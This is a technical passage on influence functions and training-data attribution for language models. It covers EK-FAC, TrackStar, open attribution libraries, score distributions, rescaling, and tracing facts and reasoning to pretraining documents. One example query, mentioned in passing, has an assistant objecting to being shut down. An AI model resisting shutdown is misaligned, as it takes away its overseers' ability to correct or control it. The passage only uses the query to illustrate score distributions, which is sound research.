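EK-FAC reduces the compute needed for preconditioning, so most of the remaining compute goes to the document gradients. Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, the same work as training on the document. Scoring a whole pretraining corpus therefore takes about as much compute as pretraining, and a naive program would recompute all the document gradients for every query.

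Filtering the corpus first reduces the amount of computation. In some of their experiments, Grosse and colleagues used a variant of BM25 to select the 10,000 documents that best matched a query's words, and calculated influence only for those. The filter biases the results. If two queries have different top documents, the difference may come from the model or just from the keyword search. The filter also removes documents that influence the completion without sharing its vocabulary, which are among the most interesting.

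Bao and colleagues filtered with sentence embeddings instead, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. This filter can find paraphrases, but the ranking can still include only documents that pass it. They asked dolly-v2-3b, a model with about 3 billion parameters, where fortune cookies come from, and it answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score was about fortune cookies and mentioned a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. The article's relevance is weak evidence for the influence method, because the filter had already selected articles close in meaning to the query.

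Query batching avoids this bias. A document's gradient is the same for every query, so a program can compute it once, take its inner product with many preconditioned query gradients, and discard it. Keeping the query gradients in memory is difficult because each has as many entries as the weights it covers. Grosse and colleagues stored each layer's part as the product of two thin matrices of rank 32. For a 16,384 × 4,096 layer, this reduces 67 million numbers to about 655,000. A query gradient compresses well because, before preconditioning, its rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the query. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the compression had a negligible effect on the scores and let the team process hundreds of queries in one pass.

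Ruis and colleagues used a faster, approximate version of the compression and could fit about 80 questions in memory. They tested their shortcuts on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Scores computed with compressed query gradients had a correlation of 0.96 with scores from uncompressed EK-FAC, and also splitting the covariance matrices into four blocks lowered the correlation to 0.93. Even when scores from their own code and a public implementation had a correlation of 0.993, about three of the top 50 documents differed on average.

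Batching still requires a gradient for every document, so both teams also scored only a sample of the documents. Ruis and colleagues went through the training data in the order the models had seen it and drew six random examples from each batch. The resulting 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, have roughly the same mix of sources as the full corpus and come from every stage of pretraining. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences in most of their experiments. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens would be about 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

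### TrackStar

Batching has another drawback. Anyone who thinks of a new query after the pass has finished must compute all the document gradients again. Storing them would solve this, but for Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model and 365 million documents, full gradients at four bytes per number would take up nearly 12 exabytes. TrackStar compresses each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers, about 120,000 times fewer. It applies the same steps to queries and documents:

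1. Compute the gradient of the loss, over all the tokens of a document but only the completion of a query. The gradient covers every parameter except the token embeddings, so it includes the attention layers.
2. Divide each entry by the square root of its typical squared size, which the training program has already estimated in order to adjust its steps. This stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating.
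3. Compress the result with random matrices. TrackStar groups the model's 32 layers into eight blocks of four and treats attention and MLP weights separately. It multiplies each of the 16 resulting gradient matrices by a random matrix on either side, which reduces it to 64 × 64 numbers. Random projection roughly preserves inner products, and the error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.
4. Correct the compressed gradient with the statistics of other compressed gradients, as described below.
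5. Scale the result to length one.

The influence of a document on a query is the inner product of the two results. In symbols,

$$u(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{v}},\qquad \text{score}(z,q)=\frac{u(z)\cdot u(q)}{\lVert u(z)\rVert\,\lVert u(q)\rVert}$$

where $v$ contains the typical squared sizes, $P$ is the random projection and $R$ is the correction matrix. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a positive score marks a helpful document.

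The matrix $R$ approximates the curvature that remains after compression. Multiplying both the query and document gradients by its inverse square root has the same effect as putting the full inverse between them. When $R$ was built from the training documents alone, the top documents often matched only the wording that all the prompts shared, such as "is located in the following country". Chang and colleagues therefore mixed in the statistics of the query gradients, giving them a weight of 0.99 for the full corpus. This reduces the contribution of the roughly 1,000 directions most common to the queries. As a result, a document's score for one query depends partly on which other queries the analyst has chosen.

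Scaling gradients to equal length made the biggest difference. In the test that trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, passages found without scaling or $R$ raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.04%. Scaling alone increased the gain to 1.95%, close to the full method's 2.11%. Without scaling, the top results were often long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Ruis and colleagues also divided their scores by the length of the document's gradient before reading the top documents. This reduces noise, but the ranking no longer follows the estimated effect of adding one copy of each document.

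The compressed gradients of all 365 million documents, more than 160 billion tokens, took up 87 terabytes. Once these are stored, scoring the entire training corpus for a new query requires only computing the query's gradient and comparing it with the stored ones. Compression makes the scores less precise, however. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at 65,536 dimensions, but there wasn't enough memory to use more.

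### Open software and what it costs to run

Until recently, most of this required a lab's internal code. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe *Bergson*, an open-source library that includes EK-FAC and the first public implementation of TrackStar. Users can store gradients and search them later, or score documents as they pass through the model and keep only the scores. The second option needs little storage and no gradient compression, but users must choose their queries in advance. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson could handle models with up to 72 billion parameters for gradient similarity and up to 14 billion for EK-FAC.

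The dattri-LLM library can run EK-FAC on larger models because it compresses the layer inputs and output gradients to 64 dimensions each before estimating the curvature. With four H200 processors and documents of 512 tokens, Liu and colleagues measured 337 documents per second for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 16 for one with 32 billion, and 5.6 for one with 110 billion. At 16 documents per second, a pool of 5 million documents would take about three and a half days, and the whole Olmo 3 pretraining mix would take about 23 years.

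Liu and colleagues report that their library, dattri-LLM, is on average 3.2 times as fast as its fastest competitor. The gaps are much larger for EK-FAC. On a 7-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM processed 84 documents per second and Bergson processed 0.5, but Bergson was using uncompressed curvature factors. When neither library compressed anything, the same job on a 410-million-parameter model took 223 seconds with dattri-LLM and 278 with Bergson.

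Liu and colleagues also compared accuracy, since compression could distort the scores. They trained three existing models for 16 more steps on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes in loss, and the time needed to score 64 queries on one B200 processor. It includes two methods based on unrolled differentiation. MAGIC differentiates through the whole training run, and SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and approximates each one.

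| Method (library) | GPT-2, 124 million | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, uncompressed (dattri-LLM) | 0.66, 17 s | 0.43, 447 s | 0.40, 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC, compressed (dattri-LLM) | 0.70, 15 s | 0.42, 50 s | 0.30, 126 s |
| TrackStar (Bergson) | 0.52, 34 s | 0.33, 289 s | 0.37, 368 s |
| SOURCE (Bergson) | 0.77, 846 s | 0.28, 28,026 s | not feasible |
| MAGIC (Bergson) | 0.83, 1,265 s | not feasible | not feasible |

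Compression barely reduced EK-FAC's correlation on the two smaller models but lowered it by about a quarter on the largest. The test is also much easier than attributing pretraining, because the runs were very short and each repeat kept everything else the same. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows. This advice can't be followed for the pretraining of many open models, because MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate checkpoints and the developers have released only the final one.

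### Attention layers and the fine-tuning stage

Grosse and colleagues left out attention because MLP layers contain most of a model's parameters and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. In Bao and colleagues' small model, attention accounted for 25% of the analysed parameters but only 14.5% of the total influence. Leaving it out still reduced the correlation with the reference from 0.61 to 0.52. The omission may matter more for reasoning than for facts, because some forms of reasoning take place in the attention layers, as Ruis and colleagues acknowledge. A document that mainly taught the model which earlier tokens to attend to could get too low a score.

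Fine-tuning also separates the completions people want to explain from the documents they want to rank. Many of the completions come from an assistant, which developers make by training a pretrained base model further on examples of good answers, while the documents come from pretraining. Grosse and colleagues took many of their queries from conversations with an assistant but calculated the scores on smaller pretrained models. Their rankings therefore concern how pretraining made the model able to produce a reply, not why the assistant gave that reply instead of another.

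Ruis and colleagues used the fine-tuned version of each model to generate the completions and compute the query gradients, and the base version to compute the document gradients and the curvature. They treated the curvature of the fine-tuning stage as the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that fine-tuning carries over every change in the pretrained parameters equally.

Bao and colleagues replace this assumption with an estimate. They treat fine-tuning as if it minimised its own loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}$ plus a penalty, $\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$, for moving away from the pretrained parameters $\theta^{\text{pt}}$. At the fine-tuned parameters $\theta^{\text{ft}}$ the gradient of this sum is zero:

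$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta^{\text{ft}})+\beta(\theta^{\text{ft}}-\theta^{\text{pt}})=0$$

A small shift in the pretrained parameters therefore moves the fine-tuned ones by $\beta(H_{\text{ft}}+\beta I)^{-1}$ times that shift, where $H_{\text{ft}}$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Combining this with the usual formula for the effect of a pretraining document gives

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\beta\,\nabla f(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top(H_{\text{ft}}+\beta I)^{-1}H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

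where $H_{\text{pt}}$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss. Bao and colleagues leave out the constant factor $\beta$, which doesn't affect the order of the documents, and approximate both curvature matrices with EK-FAC. Where the fine-tuning loss is flat, a shift from pretraining survives in full. Where its curvature is nine times $\beta$, only a tenth of the shift survives, because the fine-tuning data largely determine the parameters in that direction.

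Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. Bao and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that, in two pairs of models, the distance between the base and fine-tuned weights was at most 8% of the length of the base weights. That makes the assumption plausible but doesn't establish it, since a short fine-tuning run would also leave the weights close to where they began, even without a penalty.

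A test on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, checked whether each method's top-ranked sentences contained the fact a question asked about. With little damping, the two-stage formula found such sentences more often than BM25, gradient similarity, or a version of EK-FAC that treated the fine-tuned model as if it had been trained in a single stage. With more damping, the gaps between the influence methods and gradient similarity became small. Even the best results were far from perfect, and the test measures factual support, which is not the same as influence.

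SOURCE can handle several training stages without the penalty because it uses checkpoints saved during the run. Bao and colleagues couldn't compare their method with it because no public implementation existed at the time. Bergson now provides one, but in Liu and colleagues' test it took almost eight hours to score 64 queries against 512 short sequences on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

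## How influence is spread along the ranking

The document at the top of a ranking may have hardly changed the completion's probability, because its rank only means that its score is higher than the others'. Grosse and colleagues used two models to score a query in which an assistant refuses to trade some harmlessness for extra helpfulness. The top document they show for the model with 810 million parameters has an influence score of 0.681 nats. The top document for the model with 52 billion is a different one, with a score of 0.126 nats. One more copy of the top document would multiply the completion's probability by about 1.98 in the smaller model and by 1.13 in the larger one, even though each document is at the top of its list.

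### Heavy tails and small scores

To find out how common high scores are, Grosse and colleagues scanned more than 5 million documents with the 52-billion-parameter model and fitted several standard curves to the 500 highest scores for each query. A power law fitted best for most queries. Under a power law, the share of tail documents that score above $x$ is

$$\Pr(\text{score}>x)=\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

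where $x_{\min}$ is the score at which the tail begins and $\alpha$ determines how quickly high scores become rare. (Grosse and colleagues print $\alpha$ where this formula has $\alpha-1$, but their other statements about the curve only hold for the version given here.) For a query in which an assistant objects to being shut down, $\alpha$ is 2.28, so doubling the threshold cuts the number of documents above it by a factor of about 2.4. In a normal distribution, moving the threshold from four to eight standard deviations cuts the number by a factor of about 50 billion.

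The fitted curve has an infinite standard deviation when $\alpha$ is below 3, as it was for three of the queries. A real corpus has a finite standard deviation because it is finite, but when $\alpha$ is this low, totals and averages from a sample can depend heavily on whether the sample includes a few extreme documents.

Even the extreme scores are small in absolute terms. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a document above 1. They conclude that the model learned these completions from the combined contributions of many documents. In the counting example, a document that was the only source of a token scored about one nat for that token alone. If a model had learned a 200-token completion from a single document, that document should therefore score far above 1.

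This argument is stronger against a single source than against memorisation. If the corpus contained 400 copies of the same passage, the counting model would give each copy about 0.0025 nats per token, or 0.5 nats for 200 tokens. The scores alone don't show whether 400 documents are copies of one passage or different texts that each helped a little, so someone has to read the documents.

### Concentration and cancellation

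Influence can be spread across many documents and still be very unequal. For the queries that Grosse and colleagues tested on a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of documents accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence. But 1% of a pool of 5 million is 50,000 documents, more than anyone would read, so even the most concentrated of these rankings doesn't trace a completion to a handful of sources.

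Grosse and colleagues call this percentage "a very crude measure" because it leaves out all negative scores. Suppose ten documents each have a score of 0.1 nats, and another million have random scores, half of them +0.00001 nats and half −0.00001. The random scores cancel, but the positive ones among them add up to five nats. The ten documents total one nat, so they hold only a sixth of the positive influence, although they would hold all of it without the random scores. Grosse and colleagues therefore suspect that their percentages understate the concentration, and they know of no good way to correct them.

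Adding up positive and negative scores doesn't solve the problem. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training documents sum to zero, so their influence scores do too. In the counting example, 500 documents score +0.001 and the other 500 score −0.001. The total is zero, but that doesn't mean the training data had no effect.

The same difficulty arises when adding up the scores of a group, such as all the pages from one website. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that the sum can hide members with opposing effects. They divide a group into clusters whose contributions add up to the original estimate and measure how much the members' effects vary around the group's total. The usual group estimate tended to have larger errors when this variation was greater. An estimator that accounted for the variation predicted changes under the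 proximal Bregman response function more accurately.

### Three ways to rescale the scores

Published rankings often use rescaled scores, and the choice of scale can change which document comes first. For example, a model might have two parameters, with loss curvature 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The query gradient is (3, 12), and multiplying it by the inverse curvature matrix gives (3, 1.33). The table shows the direction in which each of three invented documents pushes the parameters, which is the negative of the document's loss gradient.

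| Document | Push on the parameters | Raw score | Divided by gradient length | Unit length on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long product list | (10, −15) | **10** | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary article | (1, 0) | 3 | **3.0** | 0.60 |
| One-line caption | (0.06, 0.24) | 0.5 | 2.0 | **1.00** |

With 1,000 training documents, the raw scores correspond to 0.010, 0.003 and 0.0005 nats. Each of the last three columns has a different winner.

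Ruis and colleagues divide each influence score by the information content of the query's completion, measured in nats. This leaves the order within a query unchanged but affects comparisons between queries. Suppose the completion in the table contains 40 nats, and a second query has a 2-nat completion and a top score of 0.001. The product list's score of 0.01 is ten times the second query's top score, but per nat it is half as high (0.00025 against 0.0005).

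Longer completions usually have more log-probability to gain, and measuring influence per nat corrects for this. But it also gives similar scores to some very different effects. A document scores about 0.01 per nat if it raises a completion's probability from 0.99 to 0.9901, or if it multiplies the probability of a 40-nat completion by 1.5.

Ruis and colleagues rescale scores by the document's gradient length because a text with a large gradient can get a high score on many unrelated queries. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured this problem in an image classifier. When they used plain influence to pick the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images, the 50,000 picks included only 4,869 different images. Their relative influence, which divides by a measure of how much the training example changes the whole model, raised that number to about 26,430.

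The article ranks first in the table because dividing by the plain gradient length ignores curvature. The article's gradient lies entirely in the direction of low curvature, where a gradient of a given length moves the parameters furthest.

Chang et al. and Sindlinger et al. scale both curvature-corrected gradients to unit length, so their scores are the cosine of the angle between the two. The caption ranks first because its gradient, though tiny, points in exactly the same direction as the query gradient.

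Scaling the query gradient divides all the scores for that query by the same number, so only the scaling of the document affects the order. With an exact curvature matrix, the order is the same as under one of Barshan and colleagues' versions of relative influence:

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}_f(z)}{\sqrt{\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)}}$$

The expression under the root is the rate at which extra weight on a document lowers that document's own loss. Barshan and colleagues derive the formula by letting each document change the model's predictions by the same overall amount, then finding which one would change the query most. In the example, one copy of the product list would produce that much change, as would about 112 copies of the caption. Together, the captions would add 56 to the raw score, compared with 10 for the list. But the corpus may contain only one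 copy of the caption, and a single copy's raw score is a twentieth of the list's.

There is good evidence that this scaling removes errors. Chang and colleagues took one extra training step on the top passages and measured the gain in the correct answer's probability. On Wikipedia sentences, scaling alone raised the average gain from 0.35% to 0.65%. They had expected that scaling might reduce the gain, since it moves passages with large overall effects down the ranking. They infer that many of the high scores it removed had been noise.

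In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) also found that plain influence often ranked outliers with large gradients first in tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they used relative influence instead. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, also uses a relative-influence score.

Scaling every gradient to the same length also promotes very short texts. A mention of Buenos Aires contributes most of the gradient of the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." but only a small part of a long page's gradient, so after scaling it counts for more in the dateline. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top ten sentences for factual queries had no finite verb, and that most of these mentioned one of the right names. They attribute this to the scaling. Cutting every document to 512 tokens, as Grosse and colleagues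 and Ruis and colleagues did, largely avoids the problem, though gradients still vary with how surprising the text is. Some long irrelevant texts rank high even with scaling. Chang and colleagues found repetitive passages near the top, in which many weakly relevant phrases had added up to a high score.

### Facts and reasoning

Ruis and colleagues used scores per nat to compare factual questions with simple mathematical reasoning questions. They added up the positive scores down to various points in each ranking. At every point, the total was higher for most factual questions than for reasoning questions. The total also varied more among factual questions, and for a few of them it was lower than for reasoning questions. The gap in totals and the difference in variation were both larger in the 35-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Results were similar at the bottom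 of the ranking.

They interpret the lower totals as a sign that the models rely less on each document when reasoning. The variation suggests that whether the pool includes a highly influential document depends more on chance for a factual question than for a reasoning question.

Completion length may explain part of the difference in size. Answering a question about the slope of a line takes several lines of working, whereas a factual answer may be one sentence. If a document makes some tokens of a long completion more likely and others less likely, the effects partly cancel. If the effects were random, a completion 100 times as long would have scores only about ten times as large, and the score per nat would fall by a factor of ten. Ruis and colleagues tested control questions that resemble the reasoning questions but need no reasoning, and these had higher totals. However, some of the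 controls have very short answers, such as "There are 21 kids in the bus," so they don't rule out an effect of length.

Ruis and colleagues plotted score against rank for the top 500 documents on logarithmic axes, where a power law gives a straight line. For questions that the larger model answered correctly, the slope averaged −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts. At these slopes, the top document scores about 9.4 times as high as the 500th for reasoning, and 7.3 times as high for facts. Reasoning scores were lower overall, but the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total, which was less expected. For the smaller model, there was no clear difference between reasoning and facts once the questions it got wrong were included.

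Influence is less concentrated for factual questions, even though a few pages could supply the answer. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before memorising it, which would spread the influence over more documents. They also consider noise as a possible factor. The steepest slope, −0.45, was for a question about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92), and its top document was an unrelated page about a lunar eclipse seen from Rawaki in Kiribati in December 1946. No other query had an unrelated document in first place, but apparently irrelevant documents appeared more often in the larger model's rankings than in the smaller model's.

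Ruis and colleagues doubt that noise explains the whole difference, because it should affect all queries equally. But the same amount of noise would distort the reasoning rankings more, since their real scores are smaller. Grosse and colleagues set aside documents whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. These documents often looked irrelevant, but the researchers did not know whether their scores were errors or real effects.

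The slopes also show that the exact order means little further down the ranking. With a slope of −0.36, the second document scores 22% less than the first, but the 102nd scores only 0.4% less than the 101st. Small errors in the estimates are enough to swap documents whose scores are that close.

### What a sampled pool can miss

Grosse and colleagues estimated how large a sampled pool has to be by comparing it with their keyword filter. They took the ten highest scores among the filtered documents, then used the fitted power laws to calculate how many unfiltered documents they would have to scan to find ten that scored as high. About 5 million were enough for most queries, although the number varied a lot between queries. A sample of that size can therefore match a keyword search, but it may still miss the most influential documents in the corpus.

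The heavy tail could make the gap large. Olmo 3's pretraining mix, for example, is about 2,400 times the size of such a pool. If scores over the whole mix followed a power law with Ruis and colleagues' slope of −0.36, its top document would score about 16 times as high as the pool's. A single decisive document would have a 1 in 2,400 chance of being in the pool. If the mix contained 400 decisive documents, the chance of drawing at least one would be about 15%, and with 10,000 it would be over 98%.

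Ruis and colleagues recognise that this could reverse their conclusion. Perhaps the models depend on particular documents for reasoning, but those documents are so rare that the sample contained none for any of the 60 reasoning questions. The scores would then be low because the study looked only at relatively unimportant documents.

They give three reasons to think this unlikely. One is that the top documents look highly relevant, while documents that contain the answers are in the pool but don't rank highly. The evidence for this is better for arithmetic than for slopes and equations. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500, with a full answer for one question. For the slope and equation questions, they found answers to only three steps.

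They also point out that a document's scores are strongly correlated across questions of the same type, but mostly not for the control questions. Both observations suggest that documents in the pool contribute something general to reasoning, but neither rules out rarer and more influential documents outside it. They argue more persuasively, at least for arithmetic, that subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are so basic that a model is unlikely to have learned them by retrieving answers from extremely rare documents.

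Choe and colleagues faced the same problem with a pool of one billion tokens. Some of their top-ranked documents had no visible connection to the completion. They couldn't tell whether the pool lacked similar documents, the completion was too incoherent to give a meaningful gradient, or the documents had helped in ways people can't easily see. Chang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring their whole training corpus, though compression errors can still rank an influential passage too low.

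## Top documents that contain the wording or the fact

A top-ranked document is easiest to interpret when it contains the completion word for word. To check that their method could find such documents, Grosse and colleagues chose six famous quotations that an AI assistant could complete. For each quotation, they scanned the training data without first filtering it by keyword, which would have selected matching text in advance. The top documents contained the quotation every time.

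For the Gettysburg Address, the prompt was the first two sentences of the speech and the completion was the next three. The top document for the 52-billion-parameter model quoted the whole speech and scored 0.452 nats. For the line "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way", the top document quoted the line in a review of the novel *The Dinner* and scored only 0.009 nats. For queries like these, all of the top 100 documents contained nearly identical passages for every model the team used.

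The team had examined many of the assistant's ordinary replies and found no clear case in which it had copied a whole sentence, or the flow of ideas in a whole paragraph. This test matters because that finding would mean little if the method couldn't detect copying. They considered the keyword-filtered documents the most relevant for finding copies, since a copied text shares many words with its source even after substantial rewording.

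The size of a document's score isn't enough to tell whether it contains the completion's wording. The only way to know is to read the document. Another copy of the Tolstoy line would multiply the completion's probability by about 1.009, which is a score of about 0.009 nats. In the same model, the top document for the assistant's refusal to become less harmless scored 0.126 nats, 14 times as high. Part of the difference probably comes from the length of the completions. The model also predicts a famous line almost perfectly already, so one more copy adds little.

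Famous passages are also the easiest case, because a large corpus contains many copies of them. If a model had memorised a passage from three or four documents, a random pool would probably contain none of them. The keyword-filtered search is more likely to find them, as long as the reply keeps the passage's wording. Grosse and colleagues accept that their models may have memorised text in subtler ways they couldn't detect.

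### Searching the top 500 documents for answers

Facts are harder to trace than quotations because documents can state them in so many ways. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 100 documents in each ranking for the answer to the query. They chose keywords for each factual question. For "What is the tallest mountain in the world and how tall is it?", these included "tallest", "highest", "Mount Everest", "29029" and "8848". For the reasoning questions, a program produced the keywords, which included every number on its own and every step in several notations. They flagged any document that contained at least one keyword, so a page with an unrelated 7 was flagged for (7 − 4) × 7. They then read the flagged documents to see which ones contained the answer.

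The researchers also gave each of the top 500 documents to Command R+, a model with about 100 billion parameters, and asked it whether the document contained the answer. For a step such as 4 + 2 = 6, they told it to count 2 + 4 = 6 or a version in words, but not 6 − 2 = 4. The model had to copy out the relevant passage, and the researchers checked its matches by hand. It found all the answers that the keyword search had found, and more. For reasoning questions, the researchers also accepted an answer spread over several documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

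With the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the 35-billion-parameter model, the rates were 30% and zero. The 7.4% represents two questions, which would be 5% of 40, so the percentages may cover only some of the questions. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and the larger model's questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. The drop from 55% to 30% is therefore not good evidence that larger models depend less on documents that state a fact.

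Ruis and colleagues also searched a random part of the pool, where they found answers to some of the reasoning steps. The table counts documents from both searches, including those that answered only one step of a reasoning question.

| Model and type of answer | Documents found | Of these, in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, full factual answer | 73 | 35 |
| 7 billion, reasoning step | 43 | 9 |
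| 35 billion, full factual answer | 17 | 15 |
| 35 billion, reasoning step | 7 | 4 |

These counts exaggerate how often an answer ranks near the top, because the researchers searched the top thoroughly and the rest only in part. The exaggeration affects both types of question, though, so comparing them is still useful. For the smaller model, 48% of the documents with factual answers were in the top 1,000, compared with 21% of those with reasoning steps. The larger model's counts are too small for a firm comparison. The full answer to one arithmetic question was split between documents ranked 896,542 and 4,997,351 out of 5 million.

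The method clearly succeeded on the question about the tallest mountain, with documents containing the answer at ranks 1, 4, 6 and 7. The top document is a list of trivia questions, and the fifth is about the highest mountain, with Everest's name and height as the answer. But this list was also in the top ten for three other factual queries, and it contains the answer to at least one of them, about the largest ocean. Some of its influence may therefore come from its question-and-answer format rather than from the fact about Everest.

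A pest control company's page about houseflies is a more specific match. It gives the common name for a housefly's larva, "maggots", and ranked sixth for the question about that name. It was not in the top ten for any other query. The second-ranked document for (5 − 3) × 12 is a set of exercises on the order of operations. One of them includes the step 5 − 3 = 2, but the document was also in the top ten for 10 of the other 19 arithmetic questions, so that step is probably not why it ranks high. The document seems to help by demonstrating a procedure. When a top document contains the answer, it's worth checking whether it also ranks high for questions it doesn't answer.

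Some documents with factual answers were in languages other than English. A Portuguese news report about a 19-year-old climber mentions that Everest is the world's highest mountain, at 8,848 metres, and a French article about Belgian politics refers to Brussels as the bilingual capital. Ruis and colleagues found eight such cases for the smaller model and four for the larger one. They noticed these only because a name or number matched one of their English keywords, so they probably missed most of the others. The two counts therefore can't show which model transfers more between languages.

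### Why keyword search finds more statements of a fact

In tests by Chang and colleagues, BM25 found passages stating the fact more often than TrackStar did, although TrackStar's passages affected the model more. When they searched the whole training corpus, the top ten results included such a passage for 84.5% of the prompts with BM25, 82.6% with a search based on sentence embeddings, and 51.5% with TrackStar. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each passage supported the fact, then checked 100 passages it had accepted and 100 it had rejected. About 13% of the acceptances and 11% of the rejections were wrong, too few to explain the gap of 33 percentage points between BM25 and TrackStar.

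Some of TrackStar's top passages were relevant to the prompt even though they didn't state the fact. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. For the prompt about whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which is the same relation with different names. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam, from which a reader could guess Dutch. But the top passage for the city where Cadillac was formed is about a gaming podcast, which looks like noise.

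A passage that states a fact has little influence once the model knows that fact. The counting example shows how quickly the effect shrinks, because a document with the right token has a raw score of

$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The score is 9 when $p$ is 0.1, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

The results of Chang and colleagues' one-step training test fit this explanation. The table shows how much the probability of the correct answer rose on average after one more training step on a Wikipedia sentence, for facts the model already got right and facts it got wrong.

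| Sentences used | Facts it got right | Facts it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as stating the fact | 0.32% | 1.10% |
| Chosen by BM25 | 0.30% | 0.66% |
| Chosen by TrackStar | 0.69% | 1.42% |

The labelled sentences achieved less than half of TrackStar's gain on facts the model got right, but 77% of it on facts the model got wrong. Much of the gap between stating a fact and influencing the model may therefore come from measuring influence after the model has learned the fact.

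However, this doesn't fully explain why TrackStar ranks those sentences low. Its mean reciprocal rank for finding them was nearly the same for facts the model got right (0.36) and facts it got wrong (0.38). TrackStar also became better at finding them as models grew and trained for longer, even though such models know more facts. Chang and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact.

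Another part of the explanation is how a document's score combines its tokens. Yu and colleagues point out that the ordinary loss gradient for a token contains the factor $1-p$:

$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

The expression on the right is the gradient of the negative log-odds. When the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the factor reduces the token's gradient to a hundredth of the negative log-odds gradient. The model often confidently predicts the token that completes a fact, so that token contributes almost nothing to the document's score. Incidental words that are harder for the model to predict can contribute more.

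In one test by Yu and colleagues, which used invented rules for sorting objects into queues, a document that taught the relevant rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Its highest token scores were on the names of the objects. When the researchers dropped the factor by using the negative log-odds, the highest scores moved to the words that stated the outcome, and the document rose to 12th place.

They also tried averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. In a test with 50 documents for each of 50 made-up functions, plus distractors, gradient similarity put only 1% of a function's documents in its top 50. This rose to 30% with the ten highest token scores, 35% with the negative log-odds and 100% with both. Repetition also makes the ordinary scores less accurate. Without distractors, EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when each function had one document, but only 45% when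 each had 50.

The new scores are better for finding statements of a fact, but they no longer estimate the effect of adding one more copy of a document. That estimate needs the factor $1-p$ because another copy of a well-predicted token changes the model very little. Removing many documents at once differs from adding one copy, and the negative log-odds also did better in retraining tests of such removals.

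To test how much BM25 relies on shared wording, *DATE-LM* replaces names in the supporting documents with related but incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The table shows the average share of supporting documents that each of three methods ranked in the top 50 for models trained on the altered text.

| Method | Pythia, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
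| BM25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Gradient similarity, unscaled | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gradient similarity, scaled to equal length | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Most of the gradient-based methods in the benchmark found more supporting documents than BM25 on this test, though unscaled gradient similarity on the largest model was an exception. Comparing that model's internal representations of the two texts, without gradients, also beat BM25, with a score of 0.63, so a method can beat BM25 here without estimating influence.

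For finding a citation, these results favour an ordinary search of the training data by keywords or meaning, because it is more likely than an influence ranking to find a document that states the claim. But the search doesn't show that the model learned the claim from that document. An influence ranking is better for finding what pushed the model towards its answer, though its top document may be about a different person with the same first name. Scoring the search results for influence would give some information about whether a document that states the claim also affected the answer. A low score wouldn't rule the document out as a source, since it could be one of hundreds that taught the model the same fact.

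Influence rankings can still provide useful evidence about a questionable answer. Chang and colleagues retrieved passages for 1,592 model answers that were wrong according to their dataset. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, and many of those answers were valid alternatives. For example, the model's answer for Ricky Gervais's occupation was "actor", while the dataset listed "comedian".

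### The order of the words

BM25 ignores word order, but influence scores can depend on it heavily. Grosse and colleagues noticed this with the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", where only the name was the completion. The most influential documents consistently mentioned the first president before giving Washington's name.

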